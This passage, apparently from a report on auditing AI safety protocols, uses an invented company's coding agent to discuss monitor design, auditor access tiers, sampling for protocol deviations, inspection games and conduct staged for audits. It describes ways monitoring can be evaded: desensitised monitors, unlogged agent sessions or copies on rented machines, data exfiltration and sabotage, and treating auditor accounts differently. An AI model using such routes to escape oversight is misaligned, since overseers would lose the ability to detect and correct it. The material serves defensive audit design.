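On OpenAI's reading, the auditor would need to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for this and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. In the system card, OpenAI reported signs of improved long-horizon autonomy in simulated attacks, but the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one set of tests by Irregular. An auditor could have confirmed that the experts made a judgement, but could have learned very little about whether the condition applied.

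OpenAI could have written either meaning so that an auditor could check it. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with commitments of the form "if this happens, we will do that". OpenAI could have promised a signed misalignment report before more than 100 employees use any model it treats as High. Or it could have made a weaker promise, limited to models that score above a stated mark on a named autonomy test. OpenAI said in February that it would make its meaning more explicit in future versions, but according to Not For Private Gain, it had still published no update by September.

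California's attorney general would not say whether his office was investigating the release. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he sued the company in November over the Hugging Face attack, under a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. His office alleges that OpenAI lacked the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. That claim is largely about whether OpenAI's protections were adequate, so a court could probably decide it without settling what the disputed cell means.

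The wording of the framework's top level, "Critical", caused a similar argument in July. Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project, who both thought that the models behind the attack had reached that level. A model can reach it by carrying out "novel strategies" for attacks on "hardened targets", so an auditor would need a definition of both phrases.

A more specific promise is easier to check, but people can still disagree about whether it was kept. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to assess each new model in four risk categories and assign each category a level from one to three. Relaying Fortune's reporting, Capital.ro's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* describes a September complaint from the Midas Project, which could not find these levels in the published reports on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI denies breaking the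 law and points out that it assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework. The public documents don't show whether OpenAI ever assigned the levels, but an auditor with access to internal records could quickly find out.

### The box-ticking objection

A company can satisfy each precise item and still miss its purpose. Suppose the invented company makes its monitor less sensitive to avoid late reviews. Flags fall from 400 a quarter to 150, staff review all 150 within 24 hours, and the late rate drops from 15% to zero. The audit result improves even though the agent has become more dangerous. Similarly, in the mock example about keeping a safety case accurate, the company could name its two monitors and hold every meeting without anyone noticing that the safety case was out of date.

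The better remedies for this keep the precise items and add to them. Vague wording does not solve the problem. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews turn into box-ticking when commitments are so loose that almost any conduct satisfies them.

One option is to test outcomes by planting 40 sessions that imitate sabotage among the agent's ordinary work, without telling the reviewers. If the monitor flags 38 and staff correctly stop 30 of those within a day, the arrangement has stopped 75% of the planted attacks, even if the table shows no deviations. This test would expose the less sensitive monitor. But the planted sessions may be unrealistic, as in the company's own test of its monitor, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. The result also depends on both whether the company followed the protocol and how well the protocol works, so the auditor should report the 75% separately from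 the count of deviations.

Another remedy is to give the auditor discretion. An auditor who finds that reviewers closed most flags in under ten seconds could report that the company met the deadline but that the reviews were not serious. The auditor can base this finding on the outcome written in the protocol, because even a competent reviewer could not have stopped a harmful session that quickly. However, discretion brings back some of the subjectivity. Another auditor might accept 30 seconds, and one who hopes to keep the client might accept ten. It helps if the auditor publishes the facts behind the judgement, in this case the distribution of review times.

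The company and the auditor can also revise the items after each audit. Once they know about the monitor's sensitivity, they can add a control that requires approval and a new test for any change to it. Revision works only against tricks already noticed, and it makes results harder to compare from year to year. It also gives the company a chance to drop the items it finds hardest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell weakening from legitimate adaptation when there is no record of changes and reasons. An auditor can limit the problem by testing the old and new items side by side for one period, though this makes the audit longer.

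## What the auditor is allowed to see

The company that runs the coding agent also keeps nearly every record an auditor would need. An insurer has to know which of those records the auditor saw to judge how much to trust a favourable report.

### Four tiers of information

Homewood and colleagues sort the sources a reviewer might use into four tiers: structural, procedural, operational and technical.

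Structural sources describe how a company intends to govern itself. They include public documents, organisation charts, board minutes, interviews with senior executives and signed statements from managers. For the coding agent, they can prove that the board approved the five conditions and that the duty manager is responsible for the review queue, but not that anybody ever reviewed a flag. The cost and the security risk are low because a few senior people can answer all the requests and the reviewer never accesses a live system. Homewood and colleagues suggest using structural sources alone for a minimal review, but an insurer would learn little from such a review beyond the company's intentions.

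Procedural sources cover how the company puts its policies into practice. They include process documents, incident reports, approval emails, request tickets and interviews with the people in charge of each process. An auditor can use them to confirm that an approval procedure exists and that someone filled in a ticket for a particular release, but not that staff work the way the documents describe. Employees who expect a reviewer to read their messages may also move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record.

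Operational sources include staff interviews, meetings the auditor sits in on, message threads, and walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows one piece of work from start to finish. An auditor who spends an afternoon beside a reviewer might see her close every flag from one noisy test system without opening it, because the team assumes those flags are false alarms. No document would mention this habit. But people are more careful when watched, and one afternoon proves little about the rest of the audit period.

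Technical sources include system logs, monitoring dashboards, test results and access to the model. With these, an auditor can run most of the tests listed for the five conditions, such as recalculating how long each flag waited. They provide the strongest evidence for most of the protocol, though a log entry with an approver's name does not prove that the approver read the request. Access to the model alone, through an API (the interface that outside programs use), is nearly useless for checking adherence.

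Homewood and colleagues list system logs under technical sources in their table, but their text also describes logs as procedural sources. Their middle option for a review consists of structural and procedural sources plus staff interviews, so a company that agreed to it could argue that it never promised to share the queue's timestamps. Without those timestamps, nobody can check the 24-hour limit. The contract should therefore list the records by name.

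### Checking one source against another

Suppose the protocol requires a human to approve any change to access permissions beforehand. On 14 April, the agent gives a contractor access to the customer database. The permissions system logs the change at 13:47, and an engineer submits a ticket approving it at 14:02. To find this violation, the auditor needs to see both the ticket and the permissions log.

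The explanation could be innocent, such as a slow clock, so the auditor compares other tickets from the same day and finds that the clocks agree. In an interview, the engineer explains that the contractor was waiting and her manager had agreed by phone. She let the request through with an override meant for outages and filled in the ticket afterwards. She adds that her team often does this when busy.

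The auditor can now go back to the log and count the actions that went through on the override with no outage under way. There were 23 among the 310 listed that quarter, and 19 of them came from the engineer's team. The auditor would not have found the deviation from the ticket alone. The log would have been enough to find it, but without the interview the auditor might have taken it for a single mistake. With only the interview, the auditor would have had to weigh one employee's account against her manager's.

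Two records support each other only if an error in one would not automatically appear in the other. Suppose an insurer initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the company breaks its approval rule, and that a company that follows the rule always has clean records. At a company that breaks it, the tickets might still look clean 50% of the time and the permissions log 20% of the time. If the two are independent, both will look clean at such a company only 10% of the time, so two clean records lower the insurer's estimate from 5% to about 0.5%. But if the log's times are copied from the ticketing system, the log will look clean whenever the tickets do, and the estimate falls only to about 2.6%, the same as with the tickets alone. The auditor therefore needs to find out where the data in each record comes from.

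### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues base their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on what the auditor sees, for how long, and how much the auditor takes on trust. They attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The system from outside, through an API; documents the company provides; key staff, on how governance works | Most of what the company states |
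| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs; the safety case; records of decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments; the system with its safeguards removed | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 (high) | Continuous, over several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of all models; detailed logs; any process or decision the auditor asks about; internal messages on safety and security | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
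| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records, training data and the hardware itself, with inspections at short notice | That nobody is using a wholly new evasion technique, compromised hardware or an unknown flaw in the cryptography |

An AAL-1 audit supports conclusions mainly about how one system behaves under test. In the paper's example, auditors with three weeks of API access report no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. They could also notice a glaring conflict between a company's policies and its other documents. But Brundage and colleagues list gaps between documentation and actual practice among the things an AAL-1 audit cannot detect, and non-adherence is such a gap. For the coding agent, the auditor could conclude that the company has written down its five conditions and assigned people to them, but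 not that staff meet them.

This is a serious limitation, because Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1. They acknowledge that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit.

At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions on direct evidence instead of the company's statements, so this is the lowest level at which they can say much about adherence. In the paper's sample conclusion, the auditors reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for one deployment. They also verify most or all of the safety case and check that the model they examined is the one in use. For the coding agent, they might conclude that staff decided on 97% of the sampled flags within 24 hours. Auditors at this level can uncover negligence and selective reporting, but a company could still hide a whole team's sessions by omitting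 them from the list the auditors sample from.

AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment of that kind. Everything the company does is in scope, and the auditor reviews major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor could then conclude that the protocol covers every significant deployment of the agent. The conclusion would lapse automatically after a material change, such as a new monitor.

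AAL-4 assumes that a well-funded organisation is trying hard to cheat. Several audit teams work separately and try to defeat the verification methods, and whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. An insurer pricing one company's coding agent would rarely need this level of assurance.

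The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI (the most capable systems) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Its summary describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, although a later passage calls AAL-3 only "very difficult". In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

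A single level for a whole audit can be too coarse for questions about one protocol. If the company gave the auditor only six months of complete queue records, the auditor could report the number of late reviews with some confidence, but would have to rely on the company's statement about which model ran. A report that gave the basis for its finding on each of the five conditions would be more useful to the insurer than one that gave a single overall grade.

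### Employees as a source

The engineer who described the override was admitting that her team had broken the protocol, and she had several reasons to keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues divide the causes of such self-censorship into psychological, organisational and legal ones. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or expect that speaking up will change nothing. They may also want to protect their pay. One study the paper cites found that groups can act dishonestly when their members share a reward, as employees of an AI company do when a release succeeds or the valuation rises. Employees may also worry that talking to an auditor breaks a confidentiality agreement. The company has its own legal worry, because an interview might reveal that it knew about a danger and did nothing, which could help prove negligence in a later lawsuit.

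Private interviews help if staff believe they will stay anonymous, but anonymity is difficult in a small team. If only three people handle permissions, the manager can guess who mentioned the override. The auditor can reduce this risk by routinely interviewing everyone in the team and by basing the published finding on the log, whose 23 entries would support it without any mention of an interview.

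Homewood and colleagues also recommend anonymous surveys, strong protection for whistleblowers, and a clear explanation from management of what employees may tell a reviewer. Their suggestion of bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance seems riskier, because an engineer who would lose money over the override has one more reason to hide it.

Because of these pressures, an auditor should give more weight to admissions than to reassurances. People rarely invent a breach that makes their own team look bad, but staff would probably say "we always get approval first" whether or not it was true.

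### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 a public dispute began over how freely OpenAI's staff could talk to outside evaluators. On 1 October the company said it had fired three researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The alleged violations included work involving an external organisation that evaluates AI models, according to CNA's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' information* (2026). The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

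Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company told him orally it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her the reason was repeated access to an executive's email, access she had asked the company to remove from her account nearly a year before.

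OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, Khushi's Reuters report of 9 October, quotes the company's claim that its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. OpenAI did not specify the violations. It added in its full statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations and that it was finalising contracts with more assessors.

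The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about the internal design of its models and suspected the three researchers of passing information to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help analyse the logs of the attack. Security staff examined the three researchers' phones and found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

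The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, the researchers say they never received a written explanation, and the messages that might have supported or refuted an accusation no longer exist. Someone may have broken a rule on handling information while doing legitimate work with an evaluator.

The dispute will affect future auditors whichever account is true. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. This is second-hand and comes from one side of the dispute. But the fear would be understandable even if OpenAI's account is correct, because the remaining staff don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong.

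Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff can interact with auditors. The invented company could name an approved channel, allow staff to answer any question about the five conditions, and list the subjects off limits. It could also promise to give written reasons if it disciplines someone over a conversation with the auditor. The channel should keep a record of messages so that either side can later prove what it disclosed. But if managers could read those messages at will, the engineer would probably never mention the override there. The auditor or a neutral third party should therefore hold the record and open it to the company only in response to a specific accusation.

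### What confidentiality costs

Companies have good reasons to limit what an auditor sees. A list of the sessions the monitor skips would be very useful to an attacker, and the agent's logs may contain customers' names or passwords. Homewood and colleagues point out that a reviewer who stores such material badly gives attackers another place to steal it from. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law and export controls restrict who may see some information, and that rival companies may worry about sharing an auditor.

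Evaluators can take their own precautions. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. METR also monitors its systems for unauthorised access. Its security measures contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers only the design of controls.

These precautions keep some useful information from the public. METR's staff may say that a company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends, because anyone can check that. But the policy asks them to avoid sweeping remarks about how capable a company's models are, except in official communications, even though they may know more about this than almost anyone outside the company.

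Other safeguards limit what the auditor can learn. The company could make the auditor read sensitive files on site, in a supervised room with no copying. This works well for a 20-page policy, but an auditor who has to match 10,000 sessions to 10,000 verdicts needs software. If the company supplies the computer and the software, the auditor depends on the company for the result. It would be better for the auditor to give company staff a program to inspect in advance, then run it on site and take away only the totals and a list of deviations. A second auditor would still have to go to the site to check the work.

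Under role separation, each member of the audit team sees only part of the material. Company mergers use a similar arrangement, in which a "clean team" reads confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. If one auditor had seen only the approval tickets and another only the permissions log, neither would have noticed the 15 minutes between the change and its approval on 14 April. At least one person needs to see both records, or the records need a shared reference number so that the team can match them.

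The company may also log the auditor's activity, including which files the auditor opens. If a leak occurs, this log helps identify the source or clear the auditor. But the company can also learn from it what the auditor suspects. A manager who saw that the auditor had opened every override from one team could warn that team before the interviews, or work out who had talked to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments in which the company cannot watch or influence the auditor's tests. Logging is compatible with that aim if somebody other than the audited teams keeps the log and opens it only after a suspected leak.

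Redacting sensitive details before the auditor sees a record is safer for customers, but the company decides what to remove. Blacking out customers' names does little harm to an audit of the coding agent. If the company also blacks out the approvers' names, the auditor can no longer tell whether a human approved an action or whether the same engineer both requested and approved it. Replacing each name with a consistent code would let the auditor see whether the requester and approver were the same, but the auditor would still need to check that the codes belong to real employees.

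An auditor can usually check the five conditions without knowing the model's architecture, or internal design. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic excludes model architectures from what its staff may share with METR. The design matters more if the monitor relies on the reasoning that the agent writes down as it works. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had warned about new designs that might make models harder to understand. With such a design, the monitor could still read every session and record a verdict, as the protocol requires, but it would have much less evidence to base the verdict on. The auditor would at least need to know that the design had changed.

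Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, in line with standards for financial audits. They also want a fair process for settling disagreements. Suppose the invented company withholds June's approval tickets because they mention an unreleased product. The auditor could offer to read them on site or accept a version without the product's name. If the company still refused, the auditor should report that the company had not shown that anyone approved the agent's actions in June, and an insurer could price the policy as if nobody had approved them.

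## How much to sample and how often to return

The coding agent runs 10,000 sessions a month. Software can match every session to a monitor verdict and recalculate how long every flag waited, so an auditor with the raw records doesn't need to sample for those tests. But a person has to read the session to judge whether an approver understood a request or whether a reviewer was right to dismiss a flag. Reading a month's sessions at ten minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, so the auditor reads a sample and draws a conclusion about the rest.

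### The chance of finding a deviation

Suppose a share p of all sessions contains a deviation. A session picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n sessions picked independently are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one deviation is therefore:

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one session in 1,000 contains a deviation, an auditor who reads 100 sessions has about a 10% chance of finding one. Reading 1,000 raises the chance to about 63%, and reading 3,000 raises it to about 95%. A sample of 1,000 contains one deviation on average, but some samples contain two or three and more than a third contain none.

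The number of sessions the auditor reads matters much more than the number the company ran. Reading 3,000 sessions gives roughly the same 95% whether the company ran 100,000 or a million. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed American companies, population size likewise has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small.

### What a clean sample shows

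In practice the auditor doesn't know p and wants to estimate it from the sample. Suppose the auditor reads n sessions and finds no deviations. A high rate would make that result unlikely, so the auditor can look for the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean sessions, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of deviations is no more than about 1%. The exact formula gives 0.99%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the approximation as very accurate for large n.

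"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a random sample of this size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this company's rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the insurer believed beforehand.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no serious complications from keyhole operations. They applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

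In PCAOB's example, which fits the rule, a sample of 60 items with no deviations may be enough for an auditor who can tolerate a deviation rate of 5%. For the coding agent, a 5% rate would mean deviations in 500 sessions a month. PCAOB points out that a missing approval does not necessarily make the accounts wrong, since the payment may have been proper anyway. But an insurer worried about one act of sabotage would probably want a much lower tolerable rate.

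Now suppose the auditor finds four deviations among the 300 sessions. The best estimate of the rate is 4/300, or 1.3%. The upper bound is about 3%, the rate at which a sample of 300 would contain four or fewer deviations only 5% of the time. The auditor can no longer support a claim that the rate is below 1%, but hasn't disproved it either, because about 35% of such samples would contain four or more deviations if the true rate were exactly 1%.

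With four deviations, the auditor would need a sample of roughly 900 to bring the bound back to 1%. The auditor should fix the sample size and the rule for extending it in advance, because an auditor who keeps adding sessions until the result looks acceptable will sometimes, by luck, clear a company with too many deviations. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering evaluation plans beforehand for a similar reason. The auditor should also look at what caused the deviations. Four forged approvals produce the same bound as four careless slips, but PCAOB expects the discovery of forgery to prompt a much wider inquiry.

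### Where the calculation fails

The sample has to be random for the rule of three to apply. The rule does not hold if the company chooses the 300 sessions or the auditor takes the 300 easiest to retrieve. The PCAOB requires that every item have an opportunity to be selected, and says the selection should ideally cover the whole period under audit. For the coding agent, the company could first hand over a fixed list of sessions, and the auditor could then select sessions from it using random numbers.

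The auditor also has to pick sessions independently of one another. Suppose that on one day in a 90-day quarter, a stand-in approved every request without reading it, so that all of that day's sessions deviated from the protocol, or about 1.1% of the quarter's sessions. An auditor who draws 300 sessions one by one from the whole quarter has a 96% chance of including at least one from that day. If the auditor saves time by picking three days at random and reading 100 sessions from each, the chance is only about 3%, even though the sample is the same size.

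The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises a deviation on reading it. If the auditor spots only 70% of them, 300 apparently clean sessions support a bound of about 1.4% rather than 1%. If the auditor never recognises one type, such as approvals from an engineer who had no authority to give them, reading more sessions will not reveal it. Conversely, a test that wrongly fails 1% of good sessions will produce about three false deviations in 300, so the auditor should recheck every apparent deviation before reporting it.

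Even a perfect sample covers only the period it came from, so the insurer is forecasting when it uses a January-to-March bound for April.

### Sessions missing from the log

The fourth assumption, that the record is complete, is the hardest to check, because a log cannot show which sessions are missing from it. Financial auditors have the same problem with unrecorded sales. The PCAOB warns that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones, and suggests starting from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents. If goods left the warehouse and the accounts show no sale, the auditor has found an omission.

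The coding agent also leaves traces outside its own log. The auditor could draw 300 changes that the agent made to the company's code and look for the logged session behind each one. If every change has one, the rule of three applies again, and the auditor can conclude that at most about 1% of such changes came from unlogged sessions. This check can't detect a session that only copied data out of the company, so the auditor would need network records for that. To find a copy of the agent on a rented machine, the auditor might start with the company's payments to cloud providers.

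Each extra source helps only if the people who could hide a session do not also control that source. An engineer who runs an unlogged copy may be able to delete its job record from the computing cluster, but probably cannot alter a supplier's invoice.

Another method, compute accounting, tracks how a company uses its computing power to check whether any large piece of work is missing from the records. Suppose the company's processors were available for a million hours last month and the known work accounts for 970,000. The remaining 30,000 hours could be idle time, measurement error or undisclosed work. This method might reveal a large hidden project but would miss a ten-minute agent session. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically challenging and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take claims about computing power largely on trust.

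### Rare and dangerous actions

The agent can change access permissions in 100 of the month's 10,000 sessions. Suppose five of those 100 contain a deviation and no other session does. A random sample of 300 from the whole month would include only about three of those 100 and have a 14% chance of including any of the five.

Stratified sampling avoids this. The auditor divides the sessions into groups, called strata, and decides separately how many to read from each. The auditor could read all 100 permissions sessions, which takes about 17 hours, and draw another 200 at random from the other 9,900. This would find all five deviations, assuming the test is correct. If the 200 contained no deviations, the auditor could put an upper limit of about 1.5% on the rate among the 9,900. PCAOB guidance on checking account balances recommends a similar approach, in which auditors examine every item for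 which they cannot accept sampling risk and may sort the rest into groups of similar items.

The auditor should also report the groups separately. Five deviations in 10,000 sessions is a rate of only 0.05%, but here it means the company broke its protocol in 5% of its most dangerous sessions.

Stratified sampling depends on knowing which sessions are dangerous. If the company labels the sessions, it can classify a dangerous one as ordinary, by mistake or on purpose. The auditor can reduce this risk by using the permissions system's own records to classify sessions. The auditor should still read some ordinary sessions, in case the agent gained permissions in a way nobody anticipated.

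Random sampling is a poor way to find a single session that could cause a disaster. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives the odds for inspectors checking seals on containers of spent nuclear fuel. If one of M seals is broken and the inspectors check n of them, their chance of finding it is n/M. An auditor who reads 300 of 10,000 sessions therefore has a 3% chance of finding the only bad one, and would need to read 9,500 for a 95% chance. For such cases the company has to rely on controls that examine every session, and the auditor's job is to test them.

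### How often to return

Some deviations leave no stored record, so the auditor can find them only while they are happening. Suppose such a deviation lasts d days and the auditor makes one brief visit at a random time in a period of T days. The auditor catches the deviation only if the visit falls within those d days, so the chance of catching it is d/T.

After the duty manager left in May, alerts went to an unread mailbox for five weeks. If nothing recorded this, one random visit a year would have had about a 10% chance (35/365) of catching it. Four visits at independent random times would have had a 33% chance, and twelve a 70% chance.

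If the company keeps its logs, an auditor who arrives in December can read May's queue records and find all 31 missed deadlines, so the date of the visit does not matter for anything the logs capture. But if the company deletes its logs after 90 days, an annual visit covers only about a quarter of the year. The contract should therefore require the company to keep its logs for longer than the gap between audits.

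Logs also don't shorten the delay before an auditor finds a problem. An auditor who visits in December finds a problem from May seven months late, when an agent may already have exploited it. Avenhaus and Krieger treat early detection as a goal in its own right, and their nuclear example shows how inspectors can choose between fewer, larger visits and more frequent, smaller ones. In the example, a store holds 100 sealed casks. Inspectors may make interim visits at the end of a quarter, and they check every cask at the end of the year. They want an average of no more than six months between a violation and its detection, even if the operator chooses the worst moment for the violation. With one interim visit, they must check 84 seals. With two, they must check 50 each time, or 100 in total, and with three, 46 each time, or 138 in total.

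In that example, a single large visit costs the least because each trip has a fixed cost and inspectors check the fewest seals in total. For an auditor with secure remote access to the coding agent's logs, each return costs very little, so frequent small samples make more sense.

Homewood and colleagues suggest a compliance review every 12 months, even in their most thorough option, because more frequent reviews may not be worthwhile. They accept that annual reviews may be too infrequent given how fast AI development changes. Companies could also choose when to commission reviews, but they might then do so only when they expect good results.

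Brundage and colleagues propose setting how often something is checked by how fast it changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough assessment once or twice a year may be enough. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Settings that can change at any time need continuous automated monitoring that alerts someone when the system departs from what the auditor approved.

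For the coding agent, the auditor might check once a year who is responsible for each condition and who may use the emergency override. A new model or monitor would trigger a review before it went into use. Software would match sessions to verdicts every day and catch an unread session within hours.

Triggered reviews happen when the risk is highest, but a company may resist one that could delay a release, and problems can build up unnoticed during a long gap between triggers. Continuous checks are fast but cover only what software can test, and they produce false alarms. If the auditor runs 20 tests a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff would investigate about 73 false alarms a year. They may start dismissing genuine alarms too, as Anthropic's reviewers did with warnings about training environments.

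### Conduct put on for the audit

Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which employees change their habits around the date of an expected review. The invented company might put extra staff on the review queue for the week of the audit and return to normal afterwards. An auditor who watched the queue that week would see prompt, careful reviews. Watching for more hours or examining more flags from the same week would only strengthen the false impression.

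Volkswagen automated this kind of behaviour. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the carmaker installed software in certain diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. According to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which together matched the official test procedure.

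The violation notice, issued in September 2015, covered model years from 2009 to 2015. More tests of the same type would not have exposed the software, because each would have triggered the clean setting. The regulator had sampled many test drives but no ordinary driving. A week after the notice, EPA (2015) told manufacturers it was adding evaluations designed to look for such devices.

An auditor of the coding agent can take similar precautions. The simplest is to draw most of the sample from weeks before the company knew the audit was coming, since the company cannot go back and review those flags on time. The auditor can also compare the audit week with the rest of the quarter. If the median flag waited three hours for review that week and 19 hours in other weeks, the auditor should rely on the 19-hour figure. A company could still build software that treats the auditor's test account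 differently, so some tests should use accounts that look like ordinary staff accounts.

Surprise visits help auditors check habits that leave no record, but the timing has to stay unpredictable. If the contract allows only one surprise visit a year and it takes place in February, the company knows there won't be another until January at the earliest. The auditor could instead draw lots each month, with a one-in-twelve chance of a visit. That averages one visit a year and makes a visit possible in any month, although about 35% of years would have none. Brundage and colleagues list unannounced site inspections only at AAL-4, their highest level, but an unannounced request for 50 session records would take little work at any level.

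### When the risk of detection deters

Audits can also prevent violations if the company expects to be caught. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on someone who has a reason to break the rules. Applications include arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion (von Stengel, 2014).

In the simplest version, the company gains g by violating the protocol. The auditor detects the violation with probability q, and the company then loses L. If it complies, it gains and loses nothing. Its expected payoff from a violation is g − qL, so a company that cares only about this payoff has no reason to violate the protocol if:

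qL ≥ g

Suppose the company could save $2 million a year by letting approvers pass requests without reading them, and would lose $10 million in contracts if the auditor found out. To remove the expected gain, the auditor needs at least a 20% chance of detecting the practice. If it affects 1% of sessions and the auditor always recognises it, a random sample of 23 sessions is enough. Bounding the rate at 1% takes far more, about 300 clean sessions, so an audit can be large enough to deter a violation but too small to give an insurer much evidence of adherence.

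Suppose instead that the violation lasts five weeks, leaves no record, and the auditor makes one random visit a year. The chance of detection is about 10%, so the loss would have to be about $21 million to deter the same $2 million gain. If skipping the approvals let the company launch a product early and earn an extra $50 million, a $10 million loss would not deter it even if detection were certain.

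An auditor who expects the company to comply may be tempted to save money by not looking, and a company that foresees this may risk breaking the protocol. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) discusses a remedy in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. For example, the audit contract could require the auditor to read 50 random sessions every month and publish that number, while keeping the choice of sessions secret.

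For AI companies, L is very uncertain. A bad finding may have no direct consequence, since one response that Homewood and colleagues describe is for the company to continue without delay. If the company keeps the result confidential, customers cannot react to it either. Courts might impose damages, but Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among the things auditing still needs. Even customers who learn of a violation may stay if no rival offers a comparable model. The person who decides may also have different incentives from the company. For instance, a manager might earn a bonus for an early launch and leave before the auditor reports.

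An insurer could make part of L more definite by stating in the policy that an undisclosed, deliberate breach of the approval rule voids the cover or raises the premium by $5 million. The threat would work only if the insurer were willing to carry it out against a large client.

The model also assumes that the company chooses to violate the protocol. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish inspection games from quality control, where faults occur at random and nobody is trying to hide them. A larger penalty will not deter an accident, such as a software update that disables the monitor, but it may persuade the company to spend more on checking its updates. Measuring how strongly real firms respond to inspections would require field trials.

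### When a conclusion expires

Suppose auditors conclude in March that the monitor reads every session, and in April the company installs a new monitor. The conclusion is still true of March, but an insurer who reads the report in June may assume it describes the current monitor.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion state the assumptions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system, and define which changes are large enough to matter. After such a change, the conclusion would be automatically flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. Alternatively, a conclusion could have a fixed expiry date. They also suggest that an oversight body could run a public tracker showing each company's policies, lead auditor and recent audit conclusions.

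Other fields already have similar requirements. Companies with an information security certificate must maintain their controls continuously, and aviation organisations must seek an amendment to their approval if a change means they no longer meet its requirements. But AI systems change much more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review.

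The coding agent shows why the threshold is difficult to set. The company updates the surrounding software every week, so if every update invalidated the audit's conclusion, no conclusion would last longer than a week, but if no update did, the conclusion would gradually become less reliable. At the 1% risk per update assumed earlier, the chance that at least one condition has failed reaches about 5% after five updates. An insurer who will accept at most a 5% risk should therefore treat the conclusion as valid for about five weeks, unless continuous checks confirm that the conditions still hold.

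Cancelling every audit finding whenever something changes would be wasteful. A new monitor undermines the finding about monitoring but not the finding about how quickly staff review flags, unless it raises so many more flags that the queue backs up. The auditor could therefore list, for each of the five conditions, the changes that would cancel its finding. Any new model version would cancel the fifth finding, which would then lapse about three times a year, given major releases roughly every 110 days.

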